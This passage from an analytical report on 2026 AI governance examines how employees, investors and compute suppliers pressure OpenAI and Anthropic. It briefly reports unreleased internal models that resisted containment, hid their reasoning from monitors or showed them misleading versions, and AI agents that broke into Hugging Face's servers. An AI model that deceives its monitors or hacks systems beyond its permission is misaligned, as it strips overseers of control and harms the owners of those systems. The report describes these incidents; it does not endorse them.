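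If enough researchers credibly threatened to leave any company that raced, and losing them would lower its payoff by 1.5, racing would be worth only 2.5 against a rival that slowed down and 0.5 against one that raced. The company would then do better to slow down in either case. But researchers who moved to another racing company would help that company, so the threat would work best if staff at every leading company made it together.

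The statement could still help to prepare that kind of action. In a comment beside his signature, Schulman said he had signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. An engineer at OpenAI can now see that senior people at Anthropic, Google and Meta share the same worry. Signing carried little risk because so many executives were on the list. By signing, Amodei and Pachocki also made it harder for their companies to deny the danger later. Employees can quote the statement back to them, but it doesn't give employees a way to force the companies to act.

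The government has given the signatories little of what they asked for. When Amodei made a longer case for pacing the industry in a September essay, Trump called the talk of a slowdown a "HOAX" that would weaken the US against China (Wright 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). However, six technology executives, including Greg Brockman for OpenAI, signed a voluntary safety agreement with the president. They promised to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways (Rozen 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*). Both promises respond to the summer's security incidents, but neither would give the government or the companies a way to slow frontier AI development.

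### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He said in posts on X that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Most earlier critics had resigned after years in the industry, presumably with their shares secure, so his warning was unusually costly. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised both companies.

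He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people could use to justify pressing ahead. His public complaint was therefore about the race itself, and he made no specific demand of Anthropic.

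Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei then published his essay on pacing. Coxon and Hubinger may well have affected when he published it, but they are less likely to have changed his mind, since he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks before Coxon resigned. Anthropic continued to train more powerful models.

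A junior researcher's departure could hardly have slowed that work, and Coxon did not rely on his departure to do so. He drew public attention to views that people inside Anthropic already held and made it easier for them to speak. Hubinger kept his job after publicly agreeing with him, which suggests that the company tolerated this kind of dissent, at least from someone so senior.

### Brockman's donation and OpenAI's policy on regulation

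OpenAI staff's best claim to a recent success concerns political donations. In 2025, Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It backs candidates who favour AI and opposes many of those who want stricter rules. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in early 2026, but it never received the money.

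Some employees saw Brockman's first donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Early in June the company published a blog post saying that no outside political group spoke for it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had shown staff a preview. Ten days after the post, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the group having "become so much of a distraction for people here", and that he had no plans to give more. The public learned of this only on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

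Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, puts more weight on the backlash outside the company. Voters had turned against AI and data centres, and about 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to reject the super PAC's money. But the campaign workers wrote in September, long after Brockman's message to staff, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, so neither event can explain his decision in June.

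Brockman told employees that his reason was the effect on them. He was writing to staff and had no need to impress the public, so his explanation is unusually direct evidence of staff influence. Public hostility and his own doubts may also have influenced him. He had missed the first-quarter date before he wrote to staff, and in May he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI.

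OpenAI employees achieved much more by objecting than they could have by donating. In July a group of them pledged more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, less than a hundredth of the sum Brockman withheld. Leading the Future still had plenty of money. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reports in *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑* that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave it $50 million, and that the firm also invests in OpenAI. OpenAI's employees did not have the influence over Andreessen Horowitz that they had over Brockman.

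Researchers also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and then, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. A person close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company in Washington. OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that the company welcomed internal debate, but that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drove its positions.

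Political conditions are a third possible explanation. OpenAI was enlarging its policy team by September because of bipartisan efforts to regulate AI across the country (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*). Just before the November midterm elections, *OpenAI's post-election power play* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) predicted that Washington would be harsher on AI companies. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it. Backing the California bill so late fits that account well, since a company gains little by fighting a bill it expects to pass.

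These explanations overlap because OpenAI's leaders learn what their technology can do largely from their researchers. A policy based on "what we're seeing" therefore depends partly on which researchers are looking and how alarmed they are. Everyone who gave an account also had something to gain. Researchers may enjoy looking powerful, OpenAI would not want to seem unable to control its staff, and a frustrated official may find it easier to blame employees than to accept that the company has changed its mind.

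Cases in which staff and political pressure conflicted are a better test of employee influence. The two agreed on the state bills, so OpenAI's support doesn't show which mattered more. They conflicted over the Pentagon contract, and both OpenAI and Google signed, though OpenAI later made some changes to its terms. They conflicted again after Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, and the leading companies kept training. Only Anthropic defied the government over the Pentagon's demands, and its chief executive agreed with the researchers. Researchers probably do shape policy when their leaders are undecided or the concession is easy to make, but there is much less evidence that they drive it.

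OpenAI also kept lobbying on matters closer to its business. Yildirim reports that it was one of the backers of a new group that will try to prevent local bans on data centres. OpenAI could easily do without its president's donation to a super PAC, but it needs data centres to grow.

### Staff who fear the unreleased models

By late November 2026, the disagreement had reached the companies' core work of developing AI models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or shown them a misleading version of it.

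Some of the worried employees think researchers can fix the problem. Others want companies to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, and a third group wants companies to stop training new ones. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that their leaders would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and noted that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. It also rejected the idea that keeping a model internal makes it safe. Anthropic has a good point, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. Keeping a powerful model inside the company would protect the public from some kinds of misuse,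 but the company could still lose control of it or keep using it to build the next one.

It is too early to tell how much the staff's fears contributed to these steps. The companies had other reasons to be careful after a summer of security failures, and federal regulators were investigating OpenAI. The employees spoke anonymously, less than two months after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. They have not published a list of names or a common demand, or threatened to leave together. Neither executives nor the employees themselves can tell how many people would act on their fears together.

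The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly moved closer to the views of their worried employees. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. After Anthropic's stock-market listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and wrote that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". But as Wright points out, neither company needs the government's permission to slow its own work, and both have continued to train increasingly powerful models.

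Some of their staff are content with that. Wright describes researchers who believe people will always be able to outsmart and control AI, however capable it becomes. Others take the danger seriously but think a company that stopped would only hand the lead to a less careful rival or to China. Nobody has counted either group. Most employees of Anthropic and OpenAI did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*, but many may simply have been busy or reluctant to sign anything.

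Employees who favour speed have had little reason to organise, because the companies are already doing what they want, so they are easy to overlook in a history of petitions and resignations. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped training, these employees could threaten to leave for a competitor that was still training, and the competitor would have good reason to hire them.

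## What can investors make a developer do?

Investors can't withdraw the money they have put into a frontier AI company, so their leverage comes mostly from money they have not yet invested and from rights they secured before investing.

### Board seats, vetoes and staged payments

The most familiar of these rights is a seat on the board. When the venture capital firm Spark Capital led a funding round for Anthropic in 2023, its partner Yasmin Razavi became a director. Donors have obtained seats too, as when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years in 2017 and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board, mainly to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. A director sees internal documents and can question executives, but has only one vote. Large technology companies also risk trouble with competition regulators if they sit on a developer's board. Microsoft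 gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, eight months after getting it, while regulators were examining the partnership.

A consent right lets an investor block particular decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, however few shares it owns. The investor can demand concessions in return for approving something the company badly wants to do, but it can't use the right to order a product launch.

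Investors can also pay in stages. The Japanese group SoftBank agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI in three equal payments. According to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), it made the second payment on 1 July with borrowed money and planned the third for 1 October. Fixed dates like these mainly give the investor time to raise the money. Investors gain more leverage when the company has to do something to earn each payment. For example, the chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the delivery and use of AMD's chips reached certain milestones, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

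An investor can refuse to join the next funding round without needing a contract that gives it that right. It can also ask for almost anything as a condition of joining, including a change in the company's legal form.

### The $20 billion that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. They disliked the cap on their profits. Ordinary shares would have no cap and would be much easier to sell on a stock market. That December, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have received shares in the corporation and given up control of the business.

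In March 2025, SoftBank made a larger sum conditional on OpenAI's restructuring when it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* set out a first payment of $10 billion and a second of up to $30 billion. If OpenAI did not complete the restructuring by 31 December 2025, the second payment would fall to $10 billion and the total to $20 billion.

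SoftBank's threat to hold back $20 billion weakened as OpenAI's value rose. The deal had fixed that value at $260 billion before the new money, or $300 billion with it. In October 2025, OpenAI's employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. At that price, the shares SoftBank and its partners could buy for the last $20 billion were worth about $33 billion. If OpenAI missed the deadline and the investors withheld the money, they would give up a paper profit of about $13 billion, and OpenAI could try to sell the same shares to someone else for more. But OpenAI would have had to find buyers quickly, and it still needed a simpler structure before it could go public.

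The deadline also gave more leverage to anyone else who could block the restructuring, including Microsoft, which had an effective veto over major decisions and would have to exchange its capped claim on OpenAI's profits for shares. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract, which ran until 2030. OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if it missed the deadline at the end of December. Its executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour, according to the Wall Street Journal.

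OpenAI and Microsoft reached a final agreement in October. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion, and extended its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

### What the attorneys general kept

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, could also have gone to court to stop the restructuring. Both are responsible for making sure that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. In May 2025, after talks with the two offices, OpenAI dropped the plan for the nonprofit to give up control. On 28 October both attorneys general said they would not oppose the revised plan, and OpenAI accepted several conditions:

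- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove them.
- When those directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI has to tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

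SoftBank accepted the revised plan too. It paid its last $22.5 billion on 26 December, five days before the deadline, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Money from other investors brought the total to $41 billion, according to TechInformed's *softbank closes 41b openai investment as stargate buildout expands*. The investors got their new shares, but two state officials who had no money in OpenAI kept the charity in control.

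It is less certain how effective that control is in practice. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the board of the business. OpenAI promised that within a year the Foundation would have a second director who was not on the business's board. The Foundation's directors would therefore mostly be reviewing decisions they had already made on that board.

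The investors' main gain was the end of the cap on their returns. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take $1 trillion in all, and that the Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, now owns 22% of the business. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the old rules and would get $220 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the Foundation would have received $4 trillion before and would get $1.1 trillion now. In this example, the Foundation does better under the new rules if the total payout is below about $1.3 trillion, but gives up most of what it would have received from a much larger one. It also holds a warrant for additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would return part of what it gave up.

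In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Further investors brought the valuation to $852 billion. SoftBank put its own stake at about 13%, for a total investment of $64.6 billion, in *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The other figures in the last column are estimates that assume the Foundation and Microsoft neither bought nor sold shares and that Amazon and Nvidia pay everything they promised.

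| Owner | Late 2025 | After the 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | about 22% |
| Microsoft | 27% | about 23% |
| SoftBank | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | none | about 6% |
| Nvidia | not separately disclosed | at least 3.5% |
| Employees and other investors | about 36% | about 32% |

Microsoft and SoftBank together own considerably more of OpenAI than the Foundation does, but neither can appoint a director.

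### Anthropic's investors have almost no votes

Anthropic's largest outside investors are in a similar position. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner's reading of the prospectus. The two stakes were worth more than $400 billion at the listing price, but both consist of non-voting stock. Even before the listing, Google had no board seat and could not own more than 15% of the company, according to court documents reported in 2025.

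The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of Anthropic's seven board seats, and the founders can outvote all other shareholders on the remaining three through a special share. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that buyers of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". He describes two exceptions to the founders' control. If most of the seven founders can't agree how to vote the special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears if the group that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public shareholders might then choose three directors, but the trust would still choose the majority.

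Investors can't choose the trustees either. The existing trustees appoint new ones to renewable one-year terms. The four now serving are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trust has not yet had a public dispute with Anthropic's management or investors, so nobody knows how firmly it would defend its position in one.

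Anthropic's investors have to rely on their contracts for leverage, and the stock-market listing reduced that leverage. Google had promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain conditions. It bought $10 billion of shares during the listing, which cut the conditional amount to $10 billion. AMD's purchase of $2.5 billion counted towards its earlier promise in the same way. The two companies can no longer withhold that $12.5 billion. Zinner cautions that the existence of these contractual rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

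### Founders who can outvote everyone

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13% of the company but controls about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, the parent of xAI. At Google's parent, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half. Outside investors can't choose a majority of the board at any of the five leading developers or their parent companies without someone else's help:

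| Developer | Who can choose most of the directors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk |

Investors buy shares with few or no votes because they expect to make money. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of American listings in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That doesn't prove that founder control makes companies better, because founders of the most promising companies may be able to insist on it.

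Even a founder with a majority of votes can find it hard to ignore a collapsing share price. Meta's shares had lost more than half their value by October 2022, when the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter urging Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by at least 20% and limit spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. About two weeks later Meta announced 11,000 job cuts, 13% of its workforce, though Zuckerberg may have been planning savings anyway. He rejected the limit on virtual reality, his favourite project, and that division lost about $16 billion the following year, more than in 2022.

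### When refusing to invest hurts

An investor's refusal matters only if the developer can't easily replace the money. Suppose a developer wants $20 billion and ten investors offer $5 billion each. Six could drop out and it would still have enough, so none of them can insist on much. If only three investors offer $5 billion each, the developer is $5 billion short, and losing one of them would double the shortfall.

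OpenAI had so many willing investors in 2024 that it could make demands of them, and it reportedly asked them not to fund several competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic is now in an even stronger position. It expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying share sale, on top of the $131 billion it already had. It has promised to pay about $70.7 billion, nearly all for compute, in the year from October 2026. Its combined cash would cover those payments more than three times over, even if it earned nothing.

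OpenAI has recently found it harder to raise money. In September it asked investors for $30 billion and wanted them to value the company at $1.4 trillion or more, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). It later cut the target to at most $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) links the reduced commitments to a fall in AI shares. OpenAI had secured $11 billion by early November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At the start of December it was still seeking the rest and had given investors more time. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients were interested.

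The investors' reluctance got them a lower price. None of the reports mentions a demand about safety, a product or who sits on the board. The refusals can't stop OpenAI's work soon, because the company raised much larger sums earlier in the year. They would matter more if they continued, because OpenAI is on course to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, according to The Information. At that rate, $11 billion lasts about three months.

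### What public shareholders can demand

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total, in a sale that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Thousands of small shareholders are less likely than a few large funds to organise against management, because each would get only a tiny part of the benefit from their work.

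OpenAI filed to go public in June but has not yet listed. In September Altman ruled out listing in 2026, telling Fortune that it would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, and that a sharp fall in SpaceX's newly listed shares was a major consideration. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, and two investors told the Financial Times that it may have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

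Anthropic's public shareholders can demand accurate financial reports and sue if the company misleads them. A developer that exaggerated its safety precautions could face such a lawsuit after an accident if the truth made its shares fall. Shareholders can also propose resolutions, but the founders can vote them down.

Delaware law gives shareholders of public benefit corporations an additional right to sue directors who neglect their duty to balance profit against other interests. In a listed company, those who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, about 22,500 shares would have been enough. One investor could claim that Anthropic took too many risks, and another that it gave up too much profit. Either claim would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision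 without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

OpenAI's future shareholders would have similar rights to information and could use the same Delaware law. They could not elect the board unless OpenAI changed its structure again.

### Faster or more cautious?

Most of the known pressure from investors has favoured growth and higher returns. OpenAI's investors wanted Sam Altman back in November 2023, and the funding terms of 2024 and 2025 pushed the company to remove its profit cap. Some of Anthropic's investors urged it to calm its dispute with the Pentagon. None of these was a direct order to release a model sooner. But shareholders whose returns are uncapped gain more from an extremely profitable company, so they have more reason to accept risks that might produce one.

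Several terms of the 2026 funding round favoured an early listing. SoftBank's payments could come sooner if OpenAI went public. Amazon paid $15 billion of its $50 billion upfront and made the rest conditional. Press reports said a listing could be one of the conditions. Altman still postponed the listing and said, "we don't feel pressure on that." He defended OpenAI's complicated structure, arguing that the company had to be free to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He evidently expects shareholders to dislike some safety measures. Falling share prices had also given him a good commercial reason to postpone the listing.

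Investors have pressed for caution much less often. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board for that purpose, and Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, became a director in 2021, the year he left. She later voted to dismiss Altman. But Open Philanthropy was a donor and did not depend on OpenAI's profits. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about AI, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Two years later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but Anthropic continued training. He has publicly doubted whether funding a safety-minded developer is worth it if this adds another competitor.

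Large pension and index funds have a financial reason to care about safety. They own shares in most big companies, so they could lose more from an AI disaster that damaged the whole economy than they would gain from one developer's success. They have done little about safety so far. At the 2024 annual meetings of Meta and Alphabet, shareholders asked for reports on the risk of misinformation from generative AI. The proposals received less than a fifth of the votes, partly because the founders held so many of the votes themselves.

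Investors who doubt they will get their money back can slow a developer without meaning to, because it can then afford less compute. Their doubts also push it to earn more from its existing models. OpenAI has told investors that its revenue will triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. Holding back a model for safety reasons next year would make that forecast harder to meet, just as OpenAI is trying to sell its shares to the public.

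## What can compute suppliers make a developer do?

OpenAI and Anthropic pay much of the money they raise to compute suppliers, the cloud companies and chip makers whose hardware trains and runs their models. A supplier that threatened to switch off that hardware could ask for almost anything, but in practice suppliers have mostly asked for bigger orders and the right to sell the developer's models.

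### Why compute is hard to replace

A large data centre usually takes two years or more to plan and build, because it needs permits, electrical equipment and a connection to the power grid. Elon Musk's xAI opened the first part of its Colossus site in Memphis in about four months in 2024, but it used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines for power. Growing local opposition makes such shortcuts harder. A developer can therefore have a signed contract for computing capacity that it cannot yet use. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has its permits and power.

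Chips are scarce too. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. OpenAI has warned investors that geopolitical tension could disrupt TSMC's supply, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks*.

Software ties a developer to the chips it already uses. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, run only on Nvidia's chips, and programs written for Amazon's equivalent run only on Amazon's. A developer that changes chips therefore has to rewrite the code that controls them. Staff wrote the report after the commission, which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand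 over internal documents.

Switching cloud providers is slow even when the developer doesn't have to switch chips. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and FTC staff found signs that it was still moving 17 months later. The evidence was a note reading "move to azure" in the public code of an old model, so the important systems may well have moved sooner.

Anthropic has reduced its dependence on any one compute supplier by running its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. It has to maintain software for all three, but it can shift some work to the others when one supplier becomes difficult to deal with.

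### Hold-up in both directions

Hold-up means using a partner's past investment in a relationship to extract better terms from it later. Suppose a supplier spends $10 billion on a data centre because a developer has agreed to pay $12 billion in rent. Once the site is finished, the best alternative customer would pay only $7 billion. The developer could threaten to leave unless the rent fell to $8 billion, and the supplier would do better to accept, although it would lose $2 billion on the project. The supplier can play the same trick on a developer that has tuned its software to the site and promised its customers a service that runs there. (The figures are invented.)

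The usual protection is a long contract with a minimum payment. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX give neither side much protection because they have a 90-day notice period.

In November 2026 the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel its contract with Anthropic and offer a new one at two or three times the price. Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept, he said, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Tripling the price would raise Anthropic's monthly bill from about $3.1 billion to $9.3 billion. The extra $6.2 billion is more than twice the company's average monthly revenue in the first half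 of 2026, though its sales have grown quickly since, and its cash would cover the difference for a long time.

Palihapitiya assumed that newly elected Democratic governors would slow the construction of data centres. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. A few days later, in response to reports that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, he said that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite to happen (凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026)). As a supplier in the middle of a negotiation, he would have reason to say this whether or not it was true.

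SpaceX would have some trouble using all of the returned machines itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that connection delays and mismatched chips had kept SpaceX from linking the site to its other data centres. But SpaceX could probably find another tenant while compute is scarce. Musk has said that SpaceX earns $50 billion a year from an investment of $35 billion. If that is right, it would recover its outlay in under nine months, before running costs, and a customer would then find it hard to force concessions from SpaceX. Anthropic is more exposed than SpaceX while the shortage lasts.

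### How OpenAI bought its way out of exclusivity

An exclusive compute supplier can hold a developer back by building too slowly, even if it never refuses a request. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies confirmed the arrangement in January 2023. If Microsoft didn't build fast enough, OpenAI had to wait or ask permission to use another provider. FTC staff cite an October 2024 report in The Information that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was not supplying servers fast enough.

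In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could look for capacity elsewhere, but Microsoft could choose to provide it instead. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training, and announced a "new, large Azure commitment" without giving its size (Microsoft, 2025). GeekWire reported that the change allowed OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project.

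Microsoft's right of first refusal could still discourage other suppliers, since they might spend months preparing an offer only for Microsoft to take the business. It didn't discourage Oracle, whose $300 billion contract with OpenAI was reported in September 2025, while the right was in force, so Microsoft evidently declined at least that order.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute in October 2025, in the same agreement that settled its shareholding and committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). Six days later, OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

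The $250 billion that OpenAI promised to spend with Microsoft overstates the price of its freedom, because it needed vast amounts of compute anyway. The promise costs OpenAI only what it loses by having to buy from Microsoft. If other suppliers would have charged 5% less for the same service, for example, that loss is $12.5 billion.

Microsoft still controlled where OpenAI could sell. Businesses build OpenAI's models into their own products through its API (application programming interface). The October agreement kept the API exclusive to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence and a panel of experts confirmed it. The main exception was for US national security customers, who could use any cloud. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April 2026 memo that the partnership limited the company's reach among business customers,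 index.vn reported.

By then OpenAI had chosen Amazon, now one of its investors, to distribute its new platform for businesses, which risked a dispute with Microsoft. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the next amendment, on 27 April, ended the "legal peril" over the Amazon deal. In it, Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so Microsoft was partly permitting something that had already begun.

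| Period | What Microsoft could block | What OpenAI gave when the period began |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2025 | Use of any other cloud | Exclusivity, alongside Microsoft's first investment |
| January to October 2025 | New capacity from others, if Microsoft chose to supply it; sales of the API on other clouds | A large Azure order of undisclosed size |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Most sales of the API on other clouds | A $250 billion Azure order and a longer licence to its technology |
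| Since April 2026 | Neither purchases nor sales, though products normally launch first on Azure | Its income from Microsoft's revenue share, and the chance to end its own payments early |

Under the October terms, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed that it had reached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI now has to keep paying until 2030, regardless of what its technology can do, but the total is capped.

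Microsoft gave up its vetoes in these negotiations in return for a great deal of money. It has also started to replace OpenAI as a supplier of models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026).

### Who supplies OpenAI and Anthropic now

OpenAI has purchase commitments of about $665 billion, mostly for compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $475 billion on cloud services, and Kahn puts its total at up to $750 billion, including chip leases. The table gives the largest published commitments to cloud suppliers. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

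| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | – |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | at least $44.9 billion |
| Amazon | $138 billion | at least $110.0 billion |
| Google | – | at least $121.3 billion |
| SpaceX | – | up to $120.5 billion |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | – |

BTW Media lists the Oracle and CoreWeave contracts. Amazon's figure combines the original $38 billion with a $100 billion extension over eight years. OpenAI's column adds up to $710 billion, which is more than the company's reported total. That total covers spending up to 2030, and some of the contracts probably run longer.

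Chip makers supply these cloud providers and also deal with the developers directly. OpenAI has agreed to take six gigawatts of AMD's chips, and in 2025 it and Nvidia announced a plan for ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) OpenAI is also designing its own chip with Broadcom.

Neither developer now relies on a single cloud for most of its commitments. That helps against a supplier that makes unreasonable demands, but much less in a general shortage, when the other suppliers have no spare capacity.

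### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Several of these suppliers also own shares in the developers. FTC staff call it "circular spending" when a cloud company invests in a developer that has promised to spend much of the money on that company's cloud.

Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the supplier's cloud services. If those services cost $6 billion to provide, on machines that would otherwise have stood idle, the supplier has in effect paid $6 billion for $10 billion of shares. If the shares then lose half their value, it is down $1 billion. If another customer would have paid the full $10 billion for the machines, the shares in effect cost the supplier $10 billion, and the same fall leaves it down $5 billion.

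The FTC staff quote internal documents from one of the cloud companies about what it could do if its developer failed. The documents described reselling the infrastructure or using it internally to recover the cost of building it.

By 2026 the developers were promising to spend much more than they received:

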